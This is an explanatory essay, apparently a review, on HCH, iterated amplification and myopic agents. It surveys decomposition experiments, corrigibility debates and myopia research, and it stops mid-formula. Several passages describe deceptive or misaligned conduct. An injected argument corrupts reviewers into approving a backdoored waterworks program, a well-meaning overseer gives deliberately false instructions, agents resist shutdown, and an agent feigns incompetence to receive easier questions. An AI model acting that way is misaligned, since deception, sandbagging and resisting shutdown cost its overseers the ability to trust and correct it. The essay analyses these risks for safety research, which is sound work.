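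Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and they might, since a copy could ask how old each character is and pass the answers up. But some copy would have to think of asking, and the judges did not notice that anything was missing because the two quotations made sense by themselves. The people who built the arguments had also read the whole review, so the hardest part of the decomposition was already done.

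### The objection from ordinary workplaces

Wentworth argued in 2022 that nobody needed these experiments to know that people are bad at splitting up problems. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and thought anyone who had worked in a company with more than a dozen people would know what to expect from it. He was deliberately one-sided, and said he was giving his intuitions, not his considered view.

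Wentworth's main evidence is that for centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem. Suppose a business owner knows what she wants from a contract but knows no law, while her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. If the two could split the task well, they would write as good a contract as an owner who was also a legal expert. Wentworth expects the expert owner to do much better. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer working with an engineer.

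He accepts that some work splits well, as production lines show. But a method that relies on delegation for everything has to split nearly every problem, including subproblems. He thinks a single problem that humans cannot split is enough to spoil the result.

An engineer who joined the discussion argued that the splitting fails because ten people can design a better device than one only by explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the whole. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by finding out that the customer never needed the feature. He expected the project to fail if a hundred people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time.

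Wei Dai, himself a sceptic about HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident. He argued that economists mostly explain the inefficiencies of firms by the fact that workers and managers want different things, while copies of H all want the same thing. A tree of copies can also devote any amount of labour to coordination. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

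Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed to charge one another for the risk each person took. This eliminated most of the negotiation. The housemates had always trusted one another to be honest, but they had not known how much each activity was worth to the others. Copies of H would lack some of the same information, since a copy does not know how much her answer matters to the person who asked for it. However, the copies could put more labour into finding out than the housemates could.

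Shah replied that elaborate procedures are expensive for a company because it has to teach them to every worker separately. In amplification, one model does every job in the tree, so a developer who teaches it a sophisticated way to collaborate teaches every copy at once. The relay participants had no such training. Shah said he would also have been much more optimistic if each of them had been given 30 minutes. Wentworth accepted the point about training but said that if the case for HCH depends on it, testing such training on people should be a high priority.

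Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether HCH's size would help. Shah noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, who could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that everything changes at a large enough scale.

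A defender of Ought added that a few people were never likely to solve hard textbook exercises in this way without extra help. Ought had planned for larger trees, with software to suggest how to split a question and to store answers for reuse. It also tended to pick tasks so hard that success would have been strong evidence for the hypothesis, which makes failure weaker evidence against it.

Small trials with untrained people therefore cannot refute the hypothesis, and Shah had predicted that they would fail while remaining fairly optimistic. But the hypothesis also has little support from evidence about people. Wentworth's evidence from workplaces is much broader than Ought's. His critics list differences between workplaces and HCH that might mean his evidence doesn't apply to HCH, but nobody has shown that these differences are large enough.

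### A million steps without an error

Language models make much larger trials possible. They are identical to one another, cheap to run in large numbers and possible to train, although they are not copies of a careful human.

In an early test of splitting problems into steps, EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, the model got 15% right when it answered directly and 66% when it worked in separate steps. With three levels, the scores were 1.6% and 17%. Splitting helped every time, but its main weakness is that a single wrong step is enough to make the final answer wrong, so accuracy still fell quickly with depth.

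*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this weakness by voting on every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests cited in the paper, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that.

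Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call of the model. The call receives the current position and returns a move and the next position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards replies whose format suggests that the model is confused. If a single call is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, then the right answer wins with probability

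pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose each call is right 99% of the time. Without voting, the system would fail after about a hundred moves. With k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, so the system has roughly a one-in-three chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With k = 4, that chance is about 99%. The system completed more than a million steps without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

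This is direct evidence against the idea that a long chain of fallible workers must go wrong. But the result depends on the right answer being more common than any wrong one at each step. The designers also supplied the decomposition, for a puzzle people have long known how to solve, the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps are defined in advance, and call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. The experiment therefore supports the same claim as Hubinger's proofs, that many small workers can carry out a known method, and also shows that they can do so when each of them makes mistakes.

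### Models that choose their own subquestions

A recursive language model chooses how to split up its own work. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the user's text in a programming environment and give the model only a few facts about it, such as its length. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the code can call further models on any part, thousands of times if necessary. The main model refers to the text by a variable name and never has to read all of it, much as strong HCH passes labels for a list too long for any copy to read.

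The tests used four kinds of task. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a collection of program files. BrowseComp-Plus requires the model to combine facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long text and add up the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to compare nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. At depth 0, the model has the programming environment but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call models that cannot delegate further, and greater depths allow more levels of delegation. OpenCode is a commonly used coding agent, tested here with the text stored in a file.

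| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The OOLONG-Pairs result is the most relevant to HCH. The texts fit easily into GPT-5's context window, but the model alone scored almost nothing, while the version with three levels of delegation scored 76. It did this even though GPT-5 delegated to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker model. However, the depth 0 version, which could write code but not delegate, got more than half of that score, and the task has only 20 questions. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, delegation added little, and OpenCode did about as well.

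Extra levels did not help every model. The OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's poorer average results at greater depths to mistakes in its code, which spread when the models it calls also have to write code.

These four tasks are hard mainly because there is so much to read, and it is fairly obvious how to divide the reading. LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems built from smaller ones that depend on each other, comes closer to testing what HCH would have to do. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems, and the recursive version solved 50.6%. The results differed widely by subject. Recursion raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%, but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about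 how to decompose the problems, the recursive version beat the plain model in every subject, solving 65.6% of the problems overall and 32.0% of those in mathematics.

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it could delegate than when it worked alone, until someone told it how to split the work. We would expect this if finding the split is often the hard part. Examples of decomposition improved OOLONG results even when they were unrelated to the task, which suggests that the ability to find a good split is not fixed.

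Training also helped, which is relevant to Shah's reply to Wentworth. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model delegating its work on unrelated tasks. Its performance on the four original tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast as an untrained version of the same system. The researchers focused the training on managing the environment and sending out questions, because they thought answering a subquestion needs little beyond general reasoning. Even if workers who have never practised delegation do poorly, trained workers may therefore do better, at least on jobs of this kind.

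Later work has not settled whether deeper trees are better. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce these systems, found that accuracy fell and running times rose at depth 2. Some models stopped searching the text and answered from memorized knowledge of physics and mathematics. Others kept making new calls to check answers they already had, and one question took more than 12 minutes. The drop in accuracy conflicts with GPT-5's gains from extra levels on OOLONG-Pairs but fits the results for Qwen3-Coder. The benefit of depth seems to vary greatly with the model and the task.

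Other researchers have studied recursion in the reasoning itself, which is closer to weak HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which the model opens a fresh workspace for each subproblem, sees nothing outside it, and returns only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues that this can keep some errors from spreading, because mistaken notes disappear when work on the subproblem ends and cannot mislead the rest of the reasoning, though a wrong answer still can.

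The same paper contains a theorem that recursion gives no advantage in computing power over a model working in a single context if the number of levels has a fixed limit, but an exponential advantage if the number can grow without limit. The theorem concerns what such models could compute in principle, so it is compatible with the practical gains at depths 1 to 3. But the large advantage, like the one in Hubinger's proofs, requires trees far deeper than those in these experiments, where some models already got worse at the second level.

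## Whether HCH's answers would be safe to act on

If HCH could solve problems far beyond any one person, no one person could check its answers, so anyone who acted on them would have to trust the way HCH produces them. Real training would give imperfect copies of H, but we can assume perfect copies to judge whether HCH itself deserves that trust, apart from any training errors.

### A tree of people who mean well

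Christiano's argument in *Universality and security amplification* starts from his expectation that if many copies of him worked on a problem together, each would honestly try to help the group reach its goal and to notice and correct mistakes. He calls this behaviour corrigible. In a text conversation, it means being honest, volunteering useful information and following the other person's instructions.

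Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of Christiano's scheme, finds the idea of perfectly imitating a person attractive. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published with Christiano's replies, describes an AI that writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily test whether the program solves them, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A perfect imitation of a person avoids this problem because its output has only the properties that the person's work would have. If the person were Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky would be more or less content to give them "the keys to the universe" and would expect to get the keys back.

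H can also decide in advance never to run a program she doesn't understand, and to drop any line of thought that starts to look dangerous. Every copy of her has made the same decision, so she doesn't have to persuade the others.

Even a well-meaning person may occasionally want to do harm. Christiano imagines feeling an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. The ten-level tree described earlier contains about 1.1 billion person-days of work, so about 1,100 of its members would be having such a day. If the lapses are independent, having three copies answer every question and taking the majority answer can fix this. The chance that at least two copies lapse on the same question is about three in a trillion, so the chance of this happening at least once in 1.1 billion questions is about 0.3%. Christiano calls this kind of repair reliability amplification and thinks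 it is probably possible. It doesn't help when a situation makes every copy fail in the same way.

### The price of prudence

The tension Christiano saw between caution and capability arises because a guarded person refuses to rely on reasoning she can't follow. If someone asks HCH for a new drug, the quickest method may be to search through millions of possible models of the disease, keep the one that predicts the data best, and follow its recommendations even though nobody knows how it produces them. A guarded H won't do that, so she will understand every step of her answer but may not find a drug.

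Refusals also add up. If a rule makes a copy turn down one question in a hundred, an answer that needs 500 replies will have about five gaps on average.

H could rule out whole subjects, such as politics, on the grounds that people reason badly about them. HCH would then be little help with moral and social questions, and fast technical progress may make those questions more urgent. A rival could also make a threat or offer a deal, and the developer would then need advice about it even if H considered the subject unsafe to think about.

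Most replies to the objections below require H to be more careful in some way. This makes HCH safer by reducing the ability that the first premise depends on.

### Good workers and a bad result

Yudkowsky mainly objects that a system can be harmful even if everyone in it is good. He uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling pieces of paper, and the whole system holds a conversation in Chinese. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese, but Yudkowsky thinks it can, even though the person inside doesn't. When the system orders from a restaurant, that person has no way to express her own taste in food.

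Yudkowsky thought that a person's good intentions affect only what she understands. Christiano had described to him a large group of people who each work for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, though nobody sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He used the example of Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks. A worker who starts the day knowing arithmetic and has learned algebra by the end can't understand the method, and Yudkowsky knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for her to use it. If the tree of workers somehow invents the method anyway, no worker can tell whether the tree is using it for good or evil.

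In Hubinger's complexity proof, copies of H run a program on a tape that none of them sees as a whole. If that program were a hostile AI, the tree would return that AI's output even if every copy answered her question honestly.

In the exchange that MIRI published, Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he replies that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures", when something in the system searches for results that nobody wanted. His plan is to start with people who aren't running such a search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. The hostile AI in Hubinger's construction runs only if someone chooses to run it, and a prudent H wouldn't.

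This is a good answer to the claim that dividing up work is enough to make it dangerous. But it requires H to recognise a dangerous search even when the questions that make it up look harmless. In an example from *Universality and security amplification*, a copy asks, "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions are reasonable and the answers can be honest, but HCH now has a plan that maximises a description of the user's values. If that description is slightly wrong, the plan could include ignoring the user's instructions.

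Christiano accepts that being sensible won't protect H from this. She has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He thinks a paranoid person alive today could conceivably manage it, but he realistically expects it to go well only because he expects progress on the theory.

Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he had doubts about people who each work for a day and can't follow what the group is doing. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far people can split up intellectual work, and proposed experiments to settle the question. HCH's safety therefore depends partly on the same unsettled question as its capability. A tree that solves hard problems may still be unsafe if the people in it no longer understand the solutions.

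### Reasoners that nobody meant to create

In this debate, a consequentialist is anything that chooses its actions for their consequences. HCH could end up running one that H never intended to create. The search for a disease model might find one, because a program that scores well could have aims of its own, as a deceptively aligned model does.

This could also happen without a deliberate search. Copies who share a memory will keep the methods and ideas that seem to work, and other copies will reuse them. After billions of exchanges, the ideas that remain will be the ones that copies tend to keep and pass on. Most may be useful, but Christiano worries that some could become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists".

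One defence would be for HCH to know at least as much as anything that runs inside it. Christiano has tried to define this property, which he calls ascription universality. Let C be any computation, and let A[C] be a question-answering system only slightly more powerful than C. An observer can ascribe beliefs to C even if C is nothing like a mind. From a chess program's moves, for example, she might infer beliefs about the rules of chess. Write E for the observer's own expectations, E₁ for those of A[C], and E₂ for those that she ascribes to C. A[C] dominates C if

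E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂. A is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. In practice, this means that the observer always sides with A[C]. If A[C] puts the chance of a break-in at 10% and C's behaviour implies 60%, she believes 10%.

Suppose a computation C designs a computer with a back door that an attacker could use. If HCH is universal, it knows about the back door too, so C has no secret to exploit. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal.

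Nobody has shown that HCH can work out all the information contained in the methods it relies on. Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, worries most about methods that work for no reason anyone can see. Suppose a search finds a large table of numbers that predicts the stock market well. HCH can easily learn to trust the predictions. But the table may also contain other information about the world, in terms that match none of the human's concepts, and HCH would have to work out all of it.

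The property also means only that the observer has no reason to expect C to fool HCH, which is weaker than a guarantee that C will fail. Whether it holds depends on the observer, since someone who knows a fact that HCH lacks has a reason to trust her own view over HCH's. And Christiano doesn't expect HCH to be universal if its copies can read messages without restriction, because complicated messages can make people behave badly.

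### How a corrupted answer travels up the tree

Christiano calls a series of messages an attack if it makes someone stop cooperating. An attack might be a clever argument that convinces H to sabotage the group.

A careful person would be hard to turn against her colleagues, but Christiano worries that unsound arguments from systems more intelligent than people might convince H of almost anything.

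Suppose a city asks HCH whether to install a new control program at its waterworks. The program has a back door, and its maker has hidden several pages of argument in one of the files.

1. H asks one copy whether the program does its job, another what it costs, and a third, the security reviewer, whether it is safe from attack.
2. The security reviewer gives each file to a fresh copy. One of them finds the hidden pages. They argue that emergency services need the back door to keep water running in a disaster, and that any public mention of it would help terrorists. A responsible reader should therefore report the file as safe and pass the argument on only to whoever asked her. She finds this overwhelming and does so.
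3. The security reviewer reads the argument. She is the same person with the same weaknesses, so it convinces her too. She reports that the program is safe and attaches the argument.
4. H reads it, agrees, and tells the city to install the program.

Nobody in this example meant any harm. The copies who checked the program's function and cost did so honestly, and their work made the final recommendation look more thorough.

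If the first reader had replied only "safe", the city would still have received a false answer, but nobody above her would have been corrupted. The argument can spread only if it survives being summarised. A string of words that works only in its exact form is lost when someone paraphrases it, but an idea that appeals to ordinary human nature can last much longer, because a reader who receives a garbled version may fill in the missing parts herself. Such ideas could even develop among the copies without an enemy planting them.

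Hostile text of this quality may be rare if only humans write it, since people haven't been very good at producing it. But a rival with a capable AI system could search for a message that looks innocent and goes wrong only when HCH works through it.

### Showing each copy only a little

Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He proposes keeping every message so simple that it cannot corrupt its reader. Wei Dai distinguishes low-bandwidth overseers, who see only small pieces of a task, from high-bandwidth overseers, who can read much more at once.

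At the waterworks, a copy would be told only that a file has a list of sections, and would get a pointer to that list. She could ask another copy about one section, and that copy could ask about a single sentence. No copy would read the whole argument. Christiano calls this method meta-execution.

To explain why it might work, *Universality and security amplification* defines how complex a question is. Christiano imagines picking questions at random by any method that isn't deliberately malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking Q, its complexity is

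k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so unusual questions count as complex. Some questions are too simple to split further. The method needs all of these to be simpler than the simplest attack on one person. It also needs every other question to split into parts that are simpler than itself. Copies could then break up any message complex enough to be an attack before anyone read it, and an attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one member. Groups made of such groups would be harder still to attack.

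Parts can be simpler than the questions they come from because many questions share them. "When did this happen?" might come up when someone asks whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that half of his random picks are parts of other randomly picked questions. If every question has 16 parts, a part has at least 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions that lead to it. The part is therefore simpler than the original question if that question accounts for less than 1/32 of the total. This is the case when someone who sees only the part is missing at least about five bits of information about the original (2⁵ = 32).

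Developers could partly test whether simple questions are safe. Someone who writes one every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce about 2 million. Christiano suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He concludes that a team could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contained no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

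These estimates are informal, and he was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one. He later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

The defence also makes HCH much less capable. Christiano uses Wei Dai's example of a person who has learned to translate French by seeing many translations. She can translate a sentence when she sees all of it, but can't explain how. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, HCH might not know French at all and would have to consult a dictionary. It would lose any expertise that people can use but can't put into words.

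Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough of these overseers could still do arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, and could treat human experts as an outside source of information. This would require a small set of simple questions and answers from which people could build all the others. Nobody has found such a set. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that it would use a set people understood. Otherwise, it would use a messy one learned from humans.

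Small messages also strengthen Yudkowsky's objection, because a copy who sees less has less chance to notice that the group is doing something wrong. Ought's film-review experiment gave an innocent example, in which two accurate quotations misled the judges. A hostile input could work like a computer program, with each copy carrying out one harmless step, so the whole tree could be unsafe even if no individual copy were corrupted.

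### When a good HCH would deceive

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger expect myopia to add some safety even if HCH itself is deceptive, or is hard to tell apart from a non-deceptive version. They credit the second possibility to Joe Collman.

Such a problem can arise even if H is good and nobody has corrupted her. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* describes a related conflict in systems that rely on human approval. People approve of a system solving the task they set, but they also approve of many other things, and the system may win more approval by providing one of those. The post's author is at least 99% confident that this affects perfectly played debates before a judge who cares about consequences. The author is less sure how much it matters in practice, and gives a 70% chance that there is no trivial fix and that developers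 can't safely ignore it.

In HCH, the conflict is within H, who may have goals other than answering the question. An altruist who answers a trivial question with a cure for cancer ignores the question openly, but in other cases being open would defeat her purpose.

Suppose a company asks HCH for a cheap way to make a chemical. While working on the problem, H realises that the chemical would be a devastating weapon. She thinks the company would ignore a warning, and would get the method elsewhere if she refused to help. So she sends instructions that look right but don't work. This answer fits HCH's definition, because it is what H would do if she knew the same things. She may be right to do it, but the company has still received a deliberately false answer.

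The company can see only that a plausible answer failed. Either a corrupted HCH or an honest one that made a mistake might have given that answer. Even proof that the answer was a lie wouldn't show that HCH was malicious, since a well-meaning H might have lied too. Checking for deception therefore can't reliably distinguish a good HCH from a bad one.

One reply is that the first HCH only needs to be an obedient research assistant. H could commit to either answering the question or openly refusing, and leave later systems to deal with badly chosen questions. People keep professional rules like this, and a developer could choose H partly because she is strict about honesty.

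This would help, but it changes the argument for safety. HCH was supposed to be safe because it does whatever H would do. With the rule, it is safe only if H would keep it even when she believed breaking it would save many lives. Allowing only direct answers or refusals doesn't solve the problem either, because H would still want the same things and could try to get her message across within the format. She would be most tempted when a single answer could change the world, for example if a developer asked how to build a much more powerful AI. Developers would want HCH's help with such questions, and it would be hard to know beforehand how H would respond.

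## What it means for an agent to be myopic

The third premise is that a myopic agent can copy HCH without a motive to deceive. Myopia is meant to prevent lies that an agent would add to serve an objective of its own. A faithful copy would still repeat any lie HCH told.

Researchers turned to myopia partly because deception is so hard to define, and a developer who trains against it directly has to say which behaviour counts as deceptive. The robot on the grid deceived its trainers by giving up something now to get more later. An agent that never makes such trades has no reason to deceive, and seeing this doesn't require a definition of deception. Hubinger thought myopia could have a simple, natural description that would leave agents able to do powerful work but never give them a reason to deceive, though finding that description is difficult.

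### Four properties with one name

Researchers use the word "myopic" for at least four things:

- Myopic training scores each action without regard to its later consequences. It is a property of the training process.
- Myopic cognition is a property of the trained agent, which does not choose its present action for the sake of later gains.
- Time-limited myopia means that the agent gives future reward no weight at all.
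- An agent can also have an objective defined only on its own output, so that it cares what it writes or does and not what happens in the world as a result.

A developer wants an agent with myopic cognition but controls only its training. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger warn that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. They also admit that nobody knows precisely what myopic cognition is. The last two items on the list are attempts to define it precisely.

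Time-limited myopia has a simple formula. An agent usually values a series of rewards as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. If γ = 0, often called a discount rate of zero, only r₀ is left.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) classifies agents by what they value, which can be states of the world, their own observations, their own internal states or their own actions. Its simplest example of an agent that values only its actions is "twitch-bot", which values only twitching.

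Neither property makes an agent safe by itself. An agent with γ = 0 that wants paperclips would still take over the world if it could do so fast enough. A patient agent that values only its own actions has a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, if it wants the highest total approval for its actions over time, it will resist shutdown to collect more. An agent that simulates HCH needs both properties, so it should care only about how closely its answer to the current question matches HCH's. Such an agent would never give people an unusually simple plan just to make their later behaviour easier to imitate.

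The words "the question it is answering now" matter more than they seem to. Let D(q) be the distance between the agent's answer and HCH's answer to question q, and let P(q) be the probability that someone asks q. An agent that minimises the average distance,

Σ P(q) D(q),

can improve its score by answering better or by making hard questions rarer. If it pretends to be incompetent, people will ask it only easy questions. An agent that takes q as given and minimises D(q) has no use for this trick. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* proposes agents of this second kind, but leaves open how to stop an agent from thinking that its way of answering influences which questions it gets. The approach also needs a firm boundary between the agent and the world. If the agent came to regard the whole universe as part of itself, an objective about its own output would become an objective about everything.

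Under all of these definitions, a myopic agent can still think about the future. If HCH's advice on a drug depends on how a trial would turn out, a good simulator has to consider the trial too. One critic thought this made an HCH imitator non-myopic. Hubinger replied that the critic was welcome to use the word that way, but that it was not the property Hubinger cared about.

### Pressing the button

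Xu and Hubinger use a small example to test whether time-limited myopia is enough. In every episode, an agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 per episode after the first, while one that never presses gets 0, so a patient agent refrains.

Refraining from pressing stands in for deception, because both give up reward now for more later. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses. They assume that the agent wants exactly the reward that training gives, so an agent with γ = 0 seems certain to press. They then describe several ways it might not.

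If the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it, each can treat its own choice as evidence about what the others choose, which is called superrationality. If an agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even to an agent that cares only about the present episode.

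Even a fairly weak similarity to its predecessor can lead the agent to refrain. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q the probability that it pressed if this agent refrains. Pressing has an expected utility of 1 − 10p and refraining has −10q, so the agent refrains whenever p − q exceeds 0.1. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT), which picks the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, avoids this problem. It presses because nothing it does now can change what its predecessor did.

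CDT does not help if the agent is unsure which step it is in. Suppose that pressing lowers the payoff of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, including the agent that presses if it is past that step. If the agent puts probability w on being past step 1,000, the expected payoff of pressing is 1 − 10w, which is negative once w exceeds 10%. An agent that considers every step of the run equally likely would therefore refrain if the run had more than 1,111 steps. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively because of what it could gain if it is in deployment.

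Uncertainty about whose action counts can have a similar effect. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate (C) or defect (D). Alice's reward comes first in each pair:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Alice: D | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the reward for what Bob tried to do and Bob gets the reward for what she tried to do. If Alice cooperates and Bob defects, she gets −1 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 0.5. The same is true of Bob. The two cells where they make the same choice don't change:

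| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Alice: D | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) |

Alice now does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. If he cooperates, she gets 1 instead of 0.5, and if he defects, she gets 0.5 instead of −1. Both players are as selfish as before, but neither has a reason to defect.

The original matrix is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because defection is only weakly dominant. Alice does better by defecting if Bob cooperates, but if he defects, she gets −1 either way. Changing the reward for mutual defection to 0 fixes this without affecting the conclusion. Cooperation is then better for both players whenever the chance of a swap is above one third.

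The last of these examples is a counterfactual mugging, in which an agent accepts a loss because of what would have happened if it were the kind of agent that refuses. The agent chooses between two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. If it presses DEFERENCE, it loses 1 and the agent of the previous episode gets 10. That previous agent could have taken 1 by pressing STOP, or continued, losing 1 and receiving 10 if its successor deferred, for a total of 9. It therefore had a reason to let a successor exist only if it expected that successor to defer. The present agent already exists, so it should apparently press STOP, but it might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to predict its choice. If it reasons this way, it will press DEFERENCE, and a deployed model might similarly defer to the goals of its earlier versions. The predecessor may also be able to predict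 the choice by reasoning about it, without a full simulation.

Xu and Hubinger blame most of these problems on agents being too clever, and suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory" under which agents would refuse such bargains. This idea was a forerunner of LCDT.

A perfectly myopic agent can still have a bad goal. It could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button", or the goal of doing well at whatever training selects for. Any sequence of actions perfectly satisfies some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this will matter much in practice, because they think that a goal such as doing well in training is more complicated than most reasonable objectives and that training would be unlikely to reach it by small improvements.

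### When short-sighted training fails to hide an incentive

The button example assumes a sophisticated agent that reasons about its predecessors. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that much simpler systems can also act for the future, even when their designers have set γ to 0. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve a system's performance but the system doesn't learn to do so. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to invest in the future, but the incentive is still there.

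Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection gains the agent 0.5 now and loses it 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want an agent that cares only about the present, so an agent passes the test by defecting.

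REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, passed consistently with γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training, which trains several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. But agents trained this way often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent's learning was still short-sighted, but the replacement step favoured agents that had done well over a longer period.

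Population-based training could fail even when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also picked up on a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, and so gets a better reward. They checked this with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, without a population. In three of the five runs they show, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection. Q-learning made the superrational mistake from the button example even though it cannot reason about other agents.

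A second test is closer to simulating HCH because the system only makes predictions. It predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable next time, and so easier to predict. Systems trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often did. An HCH simulator with the same fault might give a worse answer now to make later questions easier.

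Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits another. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most cases, though cooperation stayed as high as 20% in one setting with ten agents. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. A developer therefore can't rely on γ = 0 and has to check the whole training procedure, including how it chooses between models.

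### Whether judging each action at once helps

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has little benefit even when it works as intended. He considered a supervisor who scores each action when the agent takes it, before anyone sees its results.

Ngo's first objection is about competitiveness. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, and the algorithm works out which earlier actions deserve credit. A myopic supervisor has to know immediately whether sending the email was a good idea. Training AlphaGo this way would have required someone who understood the value of each move, instead of a program that checks who won. Ngo thought this might have set the project back by years or decades.

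He also argued that myopic and ordinary training can reward exactly the same behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's score for action a in situation s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the long-term value Q of an action satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

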